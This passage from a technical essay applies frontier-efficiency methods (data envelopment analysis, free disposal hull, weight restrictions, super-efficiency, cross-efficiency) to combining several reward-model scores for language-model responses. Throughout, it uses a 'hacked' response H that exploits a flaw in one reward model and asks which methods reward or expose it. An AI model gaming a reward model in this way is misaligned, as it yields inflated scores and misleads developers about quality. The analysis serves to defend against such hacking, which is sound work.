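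FDH score(o) = min over j of [ max over i of (yᵢₒ / yᵢⱼ) ]

where i runs over the rewards and j over the reference set, including o. For each rival j, we take the reward on which o compares best. The score is the lowest of these ratios. Against B, D's ratios are 5/6 and 4/6, and no other response gives a lower maximum than 5/6. D therefore scores 0.833, and so does E. The other four responses, including A, score 1.

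Kapelko and Ortiz (2023), in *Extending the Measurement of Composite Indicators Towards a Non-convex Approach*, describe their study as the first to build a benefit-of-the-doubt model on the free disposal hull. They apply it to the social, environmental and governance scores of food and beverage companies. In their model, a unit's weights can differ from one rival to the next, whereas a convex model requires one set of weights for all rivals. For example, A's weight could be on reward 1 in the comparison with B and on reward 2 in the comparison with H.

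Mixtures are harder to justify for single responses than for models' averages, because two texts cannot be averaged. Splicing together parts of B and H would create a new response, which might get quite different rewards. But a policy (a rule for producing responses) can choose between B and H at random. If it picks H 58% of the time and B otherwise, its expected rewards are 8.31 and 3.12, both higher than A's.

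This is a standard result in multi-objective decision theory. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) explains that random choice cannot improve the best expected result with one objective, but with several it can reach combinations that no deterministic policy can. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, prove that if expected payoffs are always finite, a random choice among finitely many deterministic strategies can produce any attainable combination exactly. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) adds that one should mix only adjacent policies, so that the line between them lies on the frontier. B and H meet this condition, but C and H do not, because B lies above the line between C and H.

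Outcomes can vary widely even when their average is good. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which choosing between two policies with probabilities of 65% and 35% beats a third, deterministic policy on both objectives. It warns that a deterministic policy may still be preferable for many problems because its results are consistent. In the mixture that beats A, 58% of users would receive the hacked response. The mixture also beats A only on expected rewards, and if the reward for H is wrong, its average quality could be much lower than A's.

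Convexity therefore suits training better than it suits choosing one response to send. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) describes a common training objective: a weighted sum of expected rewards minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Apart from the penalty, this objective depends only on average rewards. For any positive weights, either B or H has a higher weighted sum than A, so this training already favours one of them over A. But when a developer must send one of six texts, the point (8.31, 3.12) is not among the options.

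The free disposal hull seems the safer default for that choice. Simar and Wilson note that its estimates approach the true values as the sample grows, whether or not the true set of possibilities is convex, while estimates from data envelopment analysis do so only if the set is convex. The free disposal hull also limits the damage from hacked responses. H can lower another response's score only by beating it on every reward, and in this example H doesn't beat any response on every reward. But H still scores 1, as do A, B and C, so the developer needs another way to choose among the four.

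## Making reward scores usable as data

The frontier scores so far have treated a reward of 8 as an amount, like eight tonnes of wheat. Scores from data envelopment analysis don't depend on the unit of each reward, but they do depend on its zero point. That zero point is arbitrary for rewards trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, which fixes only their unit, so that a lead of one point always means a 73% chance of being preferred.

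### Scores without a zero

*Dealing with Interval Scale Data in Data Envelopment Analysis* (Halme, Joro and Koivu, 1998) distinguishes ratio scales from interval scales. Weight is on a ratio scale, so 10 kg is twice 5 kg. An interval scale has no true zero, so only differences are meaningful. Temperature in Celsius is an example, since 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C. Standard data envelopment analysis models need ratio-scale data because they divide one unit's result by another's.

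A Bradley-Terry reward is on an interval scale, and each prompt x can have its own arbitrary constant C(x). In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that if reward models settle on different constants, the minimum or median of their scores is meaningless. They add a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair. This pulls the rewards towards a common centre of zero, which helps when comparing reward models but not when taking ratios, because many rewards will be negative.

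In the example, adding 5 to every score from reward model 1 changes no preference probability, but it does change the frontier scores.

| Response | Original rewards | Frontier score | Shifted rewards | Frontier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 3) | 0.963 | (13, 3) | 0.975 |
| B | (6, 6) | 1 | (11, 6) | 1 |
| C | (3, 8) | 1 | (8, 8) | 1 |
| D | (5, 4) | 0.759 | (10, 4) | 0.835 |
| E | (4, 5) | 0.767 | (9, 5) | 0.825 |
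| H | (10, 1) | 1 | (15, 1) | 1 |

D was behind E and is now ahead. Cherchye and colleagues cite Ebert and Welsch's test for such cases, under which a composite indicator is not meaningful if its ranking changes when someone transforms the data without altering the information in them. The ranking of D and E fails this test. Adding 100 instead of 5 would lift all six scores above 0.97, so their size is no more reliable than their ranking.

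The shift does not affect which responses are on the frontier. *Translation invariance in Data Envelopment Analysis* (1990) established this for models in which the amounts in a mixture must add up to 1. A developer who only wants to know whether a response is on the frontier can therefore use raw rewards. The free disposal hull keeps the same frontier responses as well, but the shift can also change its scores for the other responses. It raised D's score from 0.833 to 0.909 but left E's at 0.833.

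Negative rewards cause worse problems. Suppose the developer subtracts 5 from reward 1 instead, so that E has (−1, 5). Its score is 0.65, and dividing its rewards by 0.65 gives a target of (−1.54, 7.69). The target for reward 1 is lower than E's current reward because dividing a negative number by a score below 1 makes it more negative. Silva Portela, Thanassoulis and Simpson, in *Negative data in DEA*, encountered this problem at a Portuguese bank where some branches were losing clients or deposits.

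If all the rewards are negative, worse responses get higher ratios. Subtracting 11 from reward 1 and 9 from reward 2 gives B a weighted sum of −8 and D a weighted sum of −11 at equal weights. The ratio of D to B is then 1.375, although B dominates D. The linear program instead sets every weight to zero and gives all six responses a score of 0.

### Distance along a fixed direction

The most direct remedy is to measure a difference instead of a ratio. The directional distance function asks how far a response can move along a chosen direction g before it reaches the frontier. With a constant input, it is

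maximise β
subject to Σ λⱼyⱼ ≥ yₒ + βg, Σ λⱼ = 1, and λⱼ ≥ 0

A distance of 0 means that the response is on the frontier. The dual shows why the zero point no longer matters:

β(o) = min over w ≥ 0 with w·g = 1 of [ max over j of w·yⱼ − w·yₒ ]

Each response still gets its most favourable weights, but its result is now the number of points by which its weighted sum trails the leader's. Adding 5 to every response's score on reward 1 adds 5w₁ to both sums, so the difference stays the same.

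With g = (1, 1), D's best weights are 5/9 and 4/9. At those weights, B and H lead with weighted sums of 6 and D has 4.56, so D lies 1.44 from the frontier. E's best weights are 0.4 and 0.6, which put it 1.40 from the frontier. The shift changes neither distance. The constant C(x) cancels in the same way, so a developer can calculate a distance within each prompt and then average across prompts, even if the zero point differs between prompts.

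The drawback is that someone has to choose the direction, which amounts to choosing relative units. With g = (2, 1), D's distance is 0.93 and E's is 1.00, so D is now closer to the frontier. Charles, Färe and Grosskopf prove in *A translation invariant pure DEA model* that neither shifts nor changes of unit affect the distance, provided that the analyst restates the direction in the new units. If a developer rescales a reward but leaves g at (1, 1), the distances change. Simar and Wilson similarly warn that the direction must be specified carefully.

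(1, 1) is easier to defend for two Bradley-Terry rewards than for tonnes and litres, because a one-point gap means the same odds of preference on both scales. A response that scores 1.44 points higher than D on both rewards would be preferred to D 81% of the time under each model. The units are still not perfectly comparable, because if people judge harmlessness less consistently than helpfulness, an equally large difference in quality will produce a smaller gap in the harmlessness reward.

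Aparicio, Pastor and Vidal Giménez (2016) show in *The directional distance function and the translation invariance property* that shifting the rewards can still change the distances under some directions. One such direction is the response's own rewards. Simar and Wilson's formulas show that this choice gives the ordinary radial measure, which depends on the zero point.

Silva Portela and colleagues derive the direction from the data instead of choosing it. Their range directional model moves each unit towards an ideal point, which combines the best values observed on each output. The score is 1 − β, which lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on units or zero points. Here the ideal point is (10, 8), and D scores 0.683 and E 0.667. But the 10 comes from H, the hacked response. Without H, the ideal point is (8, 8) and both score 0.588, so one reward model's error changes the ideal point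 used to score every response inside the frontier.

### Exponentiated rewards

Another option is to exponentiate the rewards, which turns the shift into a change of unit that data envelopment analysis ignores. The Bradley-Terry formula can be written with positive strengths, P = s₁/(s₁ + s₂), where s = eʳ. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) uses this form to rank research proposals. It scales the strengths to add up to 1, which is harmless because only their ratios matter. Adding 5 to all of a model's rewards multiplies their strengths by e⁵, or about 148, so the frontier scores stay the same. The strengths are also positive even when the rewards are negative.

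Exponentiating the rewards works badly with a convex frontier because it makes extreme scores far larger than balanced ones. A reward of 10 becomes 22,026, while a reward of 6 becomes only 403. An equal mixture of C and H then averages about 1,500 on one reward and 11,000 on the other, far above B's 403 on each. B's efficiency score therefore falls from 1 to about 0.15, while C and H stay at 1. The change favours responses that specialise in one reward, including the hacked response.

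The mixtures cause this, and the free disposal hull doesn't use any. With exponentiated rewards, its scores are 1 for A, B, C and H and 0.37 for D and E, whatever the zero points. The 0.37 is e⁻¹, because B's smallest lead over each of them, across the rewards, is one point.

A developer who wants a convex frontier can use a weighted geometric mean of the strengths. In *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge review models that multiply indicators instead of adding them, and note that the simplest version depends on units. The score here doesn't depend on units if the weights add up to 1 and the score is a ratio to the leader. The weighted geometric mean of the strengths is e^(w·y), so the score becomes e^(−β), where β is the directional distance along (1, 1). B scores 1 again, A scores 0.80, E 0.25 and D 0.24. These scores contain the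 same information as the directional distance, but on a scale where 1 means the output is on the frontier.

### Normalising within a sample

Engineers often put rewards on a common scale before combining them. Min-max normalisation subtracts the lowest value in the sample and divides by the range. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which ranks lists of recommended items, does this within each group of candidates and then raises any value below 0.0001 to 0.0001 so that a geometric mean never reaches zero.

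Min-max scores do not change when a reward model's zero point moves, but the worst response in the sample becomes the new zero. After normalisation, D has a frontier score of 0.629 and E has 0.667. Suppose the model produces a seventh response with rewards of (−5, 1), which H dominates. In ordinary data envelopment analysis, a dominated response does not affect any other response's score. With min-max scaling, the seventh response raises D to 0.827 and E to 0.813, so D now ranks above E.

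Z-scores subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) calculates them within each batch. About half of the values are usually negative, which rules out the radial score. Z-scores work with a directional distance, but using them with direction (1, 1) is the same as using raw rewards with each reward's standard deviation as the direction, so the direction depends on the sample.

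This choice can have large effects. *Sample Efficient Generative Molecular Optimization with Joint Self-Improvement* (2026) compared ways of combining three properties of candidate drug molecules, using hit ratio to measure success. Adding z-scores gave a hit ratio of 58.5, adding min-max scores gave 23.2, and multiplying min-max scores gave 38.9. The experiment covered only one protein, so it doesn't show that z-scores are better in general.

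Fixing the constants in advance removes the dependence on the current sample. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) estimates its normalising statistics from a large set of responses before training and then freezes them. A developer could do the same for a frontier, but the constants would still reflect the model and prompts that produced the earlier responses.

### Ranks and win rates

Ranks do not depend on the reward scale's zero or unit. They also limit the effect of a wildly wrong reward, since H would rank first on reward 1 whether it scored 10 or 1,000. But ranks discard the size of every difference, and they change with the sample. The radial model would also treat a rank value of 6 as twice as good as 3.

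Nasrabadi, Dehnokhalaji and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of efficiency scores in data envelopment analysis with interval scale data*, study a score based instead on how many other units beat a given unit. Each unit gets the weights under which the fewest others beat it, and its score is 1 minus the fraction of all units that beat it under those weights. With positive weights, the minimum is one response for A, two for E and three for D, so their scores are 0.83, 0.67 and 0.50, whatever units and zero points the reward scales use. The method needs an integer program, which is harder to solve, and it ignores how much one unit beats another by. In an example with ten units, raising one output of a unit from 5 to 5.5 left its score at 0.7.

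Win rates against a fixed baseline keep more of the information. If the baseline response has reward b, the formula turns a reward r into the probability 1/(1 + e^−(r − b)). Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change this probability, and zero now means that people would never prefer the response to the baseline. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses the logarithm of this probability in training. The baseline is a stock refusal for harmlessness and, for helpfulness, an estimate of the 85th percentile of the rewards of 64 sampled responses to each prompt.

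Suppose the baseline has rewards of (5, 5). B's win rate is then 73% on both rewards, while A's are 95% and 12%, and H's are 99% and 2%. H's two-point lead over A on reward 1 has shrunk to four percentage points. This shrinkage may be an advantage. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell a response that beats the baseline 99% of the time from one that beats it 99.9% of the time, even though the second has 2.3 more points of reward.

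The frontier scores depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (5, 5), D scores 0.60. With a very weak baseline of (0, 0), nearly every response beats it and D scores 0.995, so a baseline is useful only if the responses sometimes lose to it.

### Binary, ordinal and less-is-better measures

Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as toxic or not toxic, do not have an arbitrary zero point. If such a model outputs log-odds, the developer can convert them to probabilities, where zero means the label has no chance of applying.

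A single pass-or-fail result has a true zero but contains too little information for a frontier. Any response that passes has the highest possible value on that output, so it scores 1. If D and B both pass a test, D is on the frontier even though B is better on the other two rewards. It makes more sense to discard responses that fail, or to use a pass rate if the unit is a model with results on many prompts.

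Ratings from 1 to 5 rank outputs, but the steps between ratings may not be equal, and the zero point is arbitrary. A rating of 2 is half of 4, but if the scale is relabelled 0 to 4, the same ratings become 1 and 3, and the ratio changes to a third. Strictly, such ratings support only dominance comparisons. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video models, compares models in pairs on each prompt and counts the one with the higher average rating as the winner. It then fits a Bradley-Terry model to 750 of these comparisons to get the final ratings. Averaging the original ratings still assumes equal steps.

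A rubric score, such as the number of requirements a response meets, has a natural zero, so ratios between scores are meaningful if the requirements matter about equally. Short rubrics produce many ties at the top, and each tied response then gets an efficiency score of 1.

Penalties such as factual errors are better when lower. Subtracting the error count from a constant turns it into a measure where higher is better, but the score then depends on the constant. If B has no errors and D has two, D's ratio to B is 0.8 when the constant is 10 and 0.98 when it is 100. Ferreira, Caldas and colleagues (2023), in *A geometric aggregation of performance indicators considering regulatory constraints*, criticise such rescaling and note that most multiplicative models are not invariant to it either. A directional distance can use the error count without reversing it, because it measures improvement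 towards fewer errors and higher rewards at once. Charles and colleagues reverse some indicators by subtraction, which is safe because the constant does not affect the scores in their directional model.

Some scores subtract a penalty from a benefit, such as correct claims minus false ones. Halme and colleagues recommend splitting such a difference into its two parts, as profit can be split into income and cost, because each part has a true zero. They suggest giving both parts the same weight. A Bradley-Terry reward can't be split this way because it has no such parts.

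| Type of reward | What the numbers support | Admissible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward | Differences within a prompt | Directional distance along a fixed direction; free disposal hull on exponentiated rewards; win rate against a fixed baseline |
| Probability from single-response labels | Ratios | Radial score |
| Pass or fail | Two categories | Filter; pass rate when the unit is a model |
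| Rating from 1 to 5 | Order | Dominance; share of wins against a fixed baseline |
| Rubric count | Ratios, if items matter equally | Radial score |
| Penalty count | Ratios, with less being better | Directional distance towards fewer errors |

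## Restricting the weights and breaking ties

In the example, data envelopment analysis with free weights gives B, C and H the same score of 1, and the free disposal hull gives A that score too. Economists have tried to reduce such ties by restricting the weights and by ranking the tied units in other ways.

### Zero weights

Podinovski's *DEA Models with Production Trade-offs and Weight Restrictions* describes an invented university department with few students per member of staff but the most publications. The linear program puts zero weight on both undergraduates and master's students, so the department's score would not change if the analyst deleted all the student numbers.

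Banning only zero weights would leave H on the frontier, because H also scores 1 at weights of 5/9 and 4/9. At those weights, reward 1 makes up 93% (50/54) of H's weighted sum.

### How many responses tie

The number of ties depends mainly on how many reward models there are and how strongly their scores correlate. Suppose that n responses have independent rewards, with no two responses equal on any reward. Sort them by reward 1, best first. Only the k − 1 responses above the kth can dominate it. With two reward models, it is therefore undominated if it has the highest reward 2 among the first k, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected number of undominated responses is

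E₂(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For 16 responses this is 3.4. With d reward models, the kth response has to be undominated among the first k on the other d − 1 rewards. Each of the k is equally likely to be, so

E_d(n) = Σ E_{d−1}(k)/k, summed over k from 1 to n

This gives 6.5 undominated responses out of 16 with three reward models, 9.5 with four and 15.2 with eight. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, use an equivalent integral. Let xᵢ be the probability that another response beats a given one on reward i. It beats it on every reward with probability x₁x₂…x_d, and averaging over all positions gives

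E_d(n) = n ∫ (1 − x₁x₂…x_d)^(n−1) dx

where each xᵢ runs from 0 to 1. They also give an approximation for large n, (log n)^(d−1)/(d−1)!, but it is no use for small groups. For 16 responses and four reward models it gives 3.6 instead of 9.5.

These numbers are for the free disposal hull. A convex frontier usually has fewer responses on it, because it excludes some undominated ones, such as A.

The number of undominated responses depends heavily on how correlated the reward models are. If all the models rank the responses identically, only one is undominated, and if two models rank them in opposite orders, all 16 are. For two normally distributed rewards with correlation ρ, the probability that one of two responses dominates the other is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. This is 50% when ρ is 0, 67% when it is 0.5 and 33% when it is −0.5.

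*What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) notes that, in optimisation with several objectives, positive correlation between objectives makes dominance more likely and negative correlation makes it less likely. In the artificial problems of *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* (2012), correlation changed the number of undominated solutions by several orders of magnitude, making it about as important as the number of objectives. *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) also found fewer undominated solutions as correlation rose.

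The two rewards in the example have a correlation of −0.88, and four of the six responses are undominated, compared with an expected 2.45 if the rewards were independent. A developer should measure the correlation among responses to the same prompt, since a high correlation across prompts may only reflect that some prompts are easier than others. Fewer ties aren't always better, because reward models that share an error also correlate and could rank a hacked response alone at the top.

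### Three kinds of limit

A weight restriction limits the weights a unit may use. The table shows the most common kinds, where s is the minimum share.

| Restriction | Formula | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute bounds | aᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ bᵢ | Units of each reward; scaling of the weights |
| Bounds on ratios (assurance region) | a ≤ w₁/w₂ ≤ b | Units of each reward |
| Minimum share of the weighted sum | wᵢyᵢₒ / Σₖ wₖyₖₒ ≥ s | Zero point of each reward |

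Absolute bounds are the hardest to set, because few people have an opinion about numbers like 5/54 and 4/54, D's weights in the linear program. Podinovski adds that with absolute bounds the program may no longer find the weights that make a unit score best relative to the others.

Bounds on the ratio between weights are easier to discuss. A developer might say that a point on reward 1 is worth between half a point and two points on reward 2. In the example, B, C and H still score 1 under these bounds, because each has the highest weighted sum at some ratio in that range. Limits of 0.8 and 1.2 leave only B at 1. H comes second with 0.985, ahead of C with 0.963 and A with 0.955, because its weighted sum is close to B's at those weights.

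A minimum share works differently. Suppose each reward must supply at least 20% of a response's own weighted sum. For H this means

w₂ ≥ 0.2(10w₁ + w₂), or w₂ ≥ 2.5w₁

H does best at the limit, where w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2.5. Its weighted sum there is 12.5 and that of the leader, C, is 23, so H's score falls from 1 to 12.5/23, or 0.543.

The other five keep their scores. At the best weights for A, D and E, the smaller share is 23%, 39% and 35% respectively. B can use equal weights, which give it 50% from each reward. C just meets the 20% minimum, with exactly 20% from reward 1 at weights of 0.4 and 0.6. If the minimum were 25%, A and C would both score 0.941.

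A minimum share also limits how much a response can gain from one runaway reward. If reward i supplies at least a share s of the response's weighted sum, that sum is at most wᵢyᵢₒ/s. The leader's sum is at least wᵢ times the highest value of reward i in the reference set, so

score(o) ≤ yᵢₒ / (s × max over j of yᵢⱼ)

The limit for H is 1/(0.2 × 8) = 0.625, no matter how high reward model 1 scores it. This protects against reward hacking better than the ratio bounds did.

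The restriction detects imbalance, which is only sometimes a sign of error. If model 2 had given H a 3, the same as A, H would still have scored 1. The result also depends on the zero point. Adding 5 to every response's reward 2 turns H into (10, 6) and brings its score back to 1. Minimum shares therefore suit rewards with a true zero, such as probabilities. For Bradley-Terry rewards, bounding ratios and using the directional distance makes more sense, since shifts affect neither.

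With five rewards, a 20% minimum for each leaves no choice of weights, and with six, no weights can satisfy it. Cherchye and colleagues describe a version that sets limits for categories of indicators rather than for individual indicators. A developer with three helpfulness models and one harmlessness model could require at least 20% from the helpfulness models as a group.

### Restrictions as production trade-offs

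Podinovski asks what a weight restriction implies about what units can produce. In one of his examples, the resources that grow a tonne of wheat are enough to grow at least 0.75 tonnes of barley on any farm in a region. If so, the weight on wheat must be at least 0.75 times the weight on barley. Podinovski calls such an exchange a production trade-off. In the dual program it is an extra term that the analyst can add to any mixture:

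minimise Σ λⱼ
subject to Σ λⱼyⱼ + πq ≥ yₒ, λⱼ ≥ 0 and π ≥ 0

Here q is the exchange and π is the number of times the program uses it. The restriction w₁ ≤ w₂ corresponds to q = (1, −1), which adds one point on reward 1 and removes one on reward 2. Starting at B and making this exchange 4.91 times gives (10.91, 1.09). These are H's rewards divided by 0.917, so H's score is now 0.917.

No response in the example has rewards of (10.91, 1.09), but using the restriction means assuming that one could exist. Podinovski advises starting from exchanges believed possible for every unit and deriving the weight restrictions from those. The points on the extended frontier are then realistic targets.

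Several restrictions can also contradict one another. In *Proper and Consistent Production Tradeoffs in Models of Data Envelopment Analysis*, Podinovski and Papaioannou (2026) call trade-offs consistent if they never allow output from no input or unlimited output from a fixed input. They call them proper if no combination of them improves something without making anything else worse. When the trade-offs involve only outputs, as they do with a constant input, the two requirements are equivalent, and both are met exactly when some set of strictly positive weights satisfies every restriction.

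The paper applies this to 24 British universities. The input is academic staff, and the outputs are six groups of students and the number of papers. The paper assumes that teaching five fewer undergraduates frees enough time to write a paper, and that writing one fewer paper frees enough time to teach three more undergraduates. With these and a few similar trade-offs, the number of universities scoring 1 fell from 20 to 8 under variable returns to scale, and from 12 to 4 under constant returns.

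Podinovski and Papaioannou then changed one number, so that a university could produce one more paper by giving up 2.5 medical undergraduates. It could then exchange that paper for three students, gaining half a student for nothing. The average score under variable returns fell from 0.92 to 0.83, which would not look suspicious. But the restrictions now forced the weights on papers and all undergraduates to zero, so the scores depended only on postgraduate numbers. Podinovski and Bouzdine-Chameeva had already warned in *Consistent weight restrictions in data envelopment analysis* that impossible assumptions can produce normal-looking scores.

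The same could easily happen with rewards. Suppose one person says a point on reward 1 is worth at least 1.5 points on reward 2, and another says it is worth at most 1 point. With two reward models, the program sets both weights to zero and every response scores 0, so the developer will notice. With a third reward model, the program sets the first two weights to zero and ranks the responses on reward 3 alone.

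### The objection to restrictions

Førsund (2011), in *Weight Restrictions in DEA*, argues that most of this literature misunderstands the weights. A weight is a shadow price, which measures how much the score would change if one output changed slightly, not what anyone thinks the output is worth. A zero weight shows only that the data contain too little information to determine an exchange rate there, and a restriction replaces the missing information with the analyst's opinion. If values are needed, Førsund would add them in a separate second stage, as Farrell did with prices.

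Førsund is more favourable to Podinovski's trade-offs, because they are assumptions about production. But they have to hold for every unit, and he doubts that anyone could check this in a realistic data set.

Førsund's objection has less force when the aim is to combine indicators rather than estimate a production function. He makes this distinction about the study that introduced assurance regions, which compared six possible sites in Texas for a physics laboratory. The original model had put five of the six on the frontier. A developer choosing a response is in much the same position as the people choosing that site. Still, Førsund's two stages are attractive for rewards. The developer could first discard dominated responses, which takes no value judgement, and then apply openly stated weights to the rest. Weight restrictions mix the two steps, which makes it hard to tell whether a response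 scored badly because of its rewards or because of the limits someone set on the weights.

### What a trade-off between rewards could mean

A trade-off between two rewards could describe what the language model can write. The restriction w₁ ≤ w₂ would then mean that any response can be rewritten to gain a point on reward 1 while losing at most one point on reward 2. A developer can test this by rewriting responses and scoring the new versions. However, a rewrite might gain its point by exploiting a flaw in reward model 1, and it would still pass the test.

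A weight restriction could also be a claim about what people want, such as how much helpfulness they would give up for a more harmless answer. Users, along with whoever is responsible for harm to others, have a better claim than engineers to answer that question. Cherchye and colleagues show how to turn disagreement into limits. Eleven experts each divided 100 points among seven indicators of a knowledge economy, and the lowest and highest allocations for each indicator became its minimum and maximum shares. For the use of internet banking, these were 7% and 22%. Cherchye and colleagues argue that experts can agree on such ranges more easily than on exact weights.

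With this method, an extra expert can only widen the limits or leave them unchanged. One of the eleven experts gave no points to reading literacy, so its minimum share was zero. A developer who asked thousands of users would probably have almost no limits, and might do better to ignore the highest and lowest 5% or 10% of answers.

If both reward models predict the same quality, neither kind of claim is relevant, and the weights should depend on how accurate each model is. The developer has to estimate that accuracy by comparing each model's scores with human ratings.

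### Super-efficiency and maximum margins

Even good restrictions can leave ties. With the 20% minimum share, B and C both still score 1. Super-efficiency, which Andersen and Petersen proposed in 1993, breaks ties by removing a response from its own reference set:

super(o) = max over w ≥ 0 of [ w·yₒ / max over j ≠ o of w·yⱼ ]

A response on the frontier can now score above 1, and the excess measures how far it is ahead of the rest. Responses inside the frontier keep their old scores. In the example, C gets 8/6 = 1.33, because the next-highest score from reward model 2 is B's 6. H, the hacked response, gets 10/8 = 1.25 and now ranks above B, which gets 1.09. If reward model 1 had given H 11 instead of 10, H would have ranked first.

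Super-efficiency favors responses that are unlike the others. If a second response had the same rewards as B, B's score would fall to exactly 1. Models often give several similar good answers to a prompt, while a strange answer that exploits a reward model may appear only once. So a very high super-efficiency score is at least as good a reason to inspect a response as to select it.

Akahoshi, Ueda and Kitahara (2026), in *A Unified Maximum-Margin Framework for Data Envelopment Analysis*, propose a version whose scores stay between 0 and 1. The idea comes from support vector machines, which separate two classes of data by the widest possible gap. The program looks for weights that give the unit a high score and also keep every rival at least a margin t below 1. With a constant input, it is

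maximise w·yₒ − α(1 − t)
subject to w·yₒ ≤ 1, w·yⱼ ≤ 1 − t for every j ≠ o, w ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ 1

The analyst chooses α, which sets the importance of the margin. When α is 0, the score is the ordinary one.

The paper tests the model on two artificial data sets. The first has nine units, each with an input of 1 and two outputs, and four of them tie at 1 under the ordinary model. With α = 0.1, the unit with outputs (7, 6) comes first at 0.9152, followed by (8, 2) at 0.9125, (1, 10) at 0.9100 and (3, 9) at 0.9030. The second has ten units with four inputs and four outputs. All ten tie at 1 under that model, and the new scores separate them, ranging from 0.9075 to 0.9680. The method breaks the ties in both sets, but because the data are invented, we can't check whether it ranks the better units first.

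Akahoshi and colleagues leave open when their ranking would differ from the super-efficiency ranking. Solving the program by hand shows that the two never differ, apart from ties at 0. If a unit has super-efficiency S, its weighted sum can be at most S(1 − t), and no more than 1. When S is at least 1, the best choice is 1 − t = 1/S, which gives a score of 1 − α/S. When S is below 1, the best choice is t = 0, which gives a score of S − α. Both formulas assume that α is smaller than S; otherwise the score is 0. The formulas reproduce the paper's results. For example, (8, 2) has S = 8/7, which gives 1 − 0.1 × 7/8 = 0.9125.

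A higher S always means a higher score, so the maximum-margin model also ranks C first, H second and B third. Neither method brings back fixed weights, but both rank H above B.

Another way to rank units on the frontier, which Førsund mentions, is to count how often each one serves as a benchmark for units inside the frontier. B is part of the mixtures for three responses (A, D and E), H for two (A and D) and C for one (E), so B ranks first. This method also keeps the weights free, but the ranking of the best responses then depends on the weaker ones.

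### Cross-efficiency and common weights

Cross-efficiency scores each response under every response's best weights and averages the results. Supporters compare it to a democratic vote, in which peers judge each unit. However, the best weights are often not unique, so different software could return different weights for the same data. For example, C scores 1 whenever the weight on reward 1 is between 0 and 0.4, and H scores 1 whenever it is between 5/9 and 1.

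The last two columns of the table show the effect. In both, B's weights are equal and C's are 0.4 and 0.6. H's weights are 5/9 and 4/9 in the first version, while all its weight is on reward 1 in the second.

| Response | Super-efficiency | Maximum margin, α = 0.1 | Cross-efficiency, H at 5/9 and 4/9 | Cross-efficiency, H at 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.963 | 0.863 | 0.912 | 0.885 |
| B | 1.091 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.933 |
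| C | 1.333 | 0.925 | 0.921 | 0.826 |
| D | 0.759 | 0.659 | 0.749 | 0.706 |
| E | 0.767 | 0.667 | 0.751 | 0.694 |
| H | 1.250 | 0.920 | 0.908 | 0.908 |

H moves from fourth place to second, although its rewards and every unit's own score are unchanged. Analysts usually add a secondary goal to settle the choice of weights. An "aggressive" rule picks the weights that give the other units the lowest scores, and a "benevolent" rule picks those that give them the highest. Førsund objects that this makes the weights unique but doesn't give the average any meaning, since each set of weights comes from a separate problem. He also points out that the analyst makes all the choices, so the units aren't voting or competing.

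With a constant input, cross-efficiency is an ordinary fixed-weight score. Each response's weights, scaled so that the leader gets 1, produce a weighted sum for every response. Cross-efficiency averages these sums, which is the same as computing one weighted sum with the averaged weights. In the example, the weight on reward 1 is between 0.43 and 0.55, depending on which best weights the software returns, and B leads throughout that range.

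Those fixed weights depend on the sample, so hacked responses can distort them. Suppose the language model produces a second copy of H, and the software puts all the weight on reward 1 for both copies, with the other weights as in the table. The average weight on reward 1 rises to 0.58, and H replaces B in first place. A language model that had learned to hack reward model 1 would produce many such copies, and each would shift the weights further in H's favour.

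Other methods use a rule to choose one common set of weights, such as maximizing the average score. In the example, this rule gives weights of 5/9 and 4/9, and B and H tie at 1. Maximizing the lowest score gives equal weights instead, and B wins alone. Common weights make scores easy to compare, but they are fixed weights again, chosen indirectly through the rule. A developer who accepts this could state the weights and defend them, which would at least keep them from changing with every new batch of responses.

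## Handling noise, outliers and small samples

The worked examples so far have taken the six responses and their rewards at face value, but the estimated frontier can be in the wrong place. A small sample may miss the best responses the language model can produce, which puts the frontier too low. Errors in the rewards tend to put it too high. A single extreme response such as H can also move a whole section of the frontier.

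### Too few responses

If every reward is correct, frontier scores come out too high, because the estimated frontier rests only on responses the model happened to produce and so lies inside the true one. For example, suppose a single reward model gives scores spread evenly between 0 and 10. A response with a reward of 6 has a true frontier score of 0.6. The highest of n rewards averages 10n/(n + 1), which is 8.9 for a group of 8 and 9.8 for a group of 64. Dividing 6 by these averages gives the same response a score of 0.68 in the small group and 0.61 in the large one. Frontier scores from groups of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

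The error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−κ), where a larger κ means faster learning. For p inputs and q outputs, Simar and Wilson give

κ = 1/(p + q) for the free disposal hull
κ = 2/(p + q + 1) for data envelopment analysis with variable returns

An estimator's error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(-κ), where n is the sample size. A parametric model, which assumes a formula for the frontier, has κ = 1/2 if the formula is right. For an estimator with a different κ, n observations are therefore about as informative as n^(2κ) observations in such a model. With the free disposal hull and five dimensions, 1,000 observations are equivalent to about 16.

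A constant input adds no dimension, so only the rewards need counting. The table gives effective sample sizes for groups of 8, 16 and 64 responses.

| Number of rewards | Free disposal hull: 8 / 16 / 64 | Data envelopment analysis: 8 / 16 / 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 / 6.3 / 16 | 8 / 16 / 64 |
| 5 | 2.3 / 3.0 / 5.3 | 4.0 / 6.3 / 16 |
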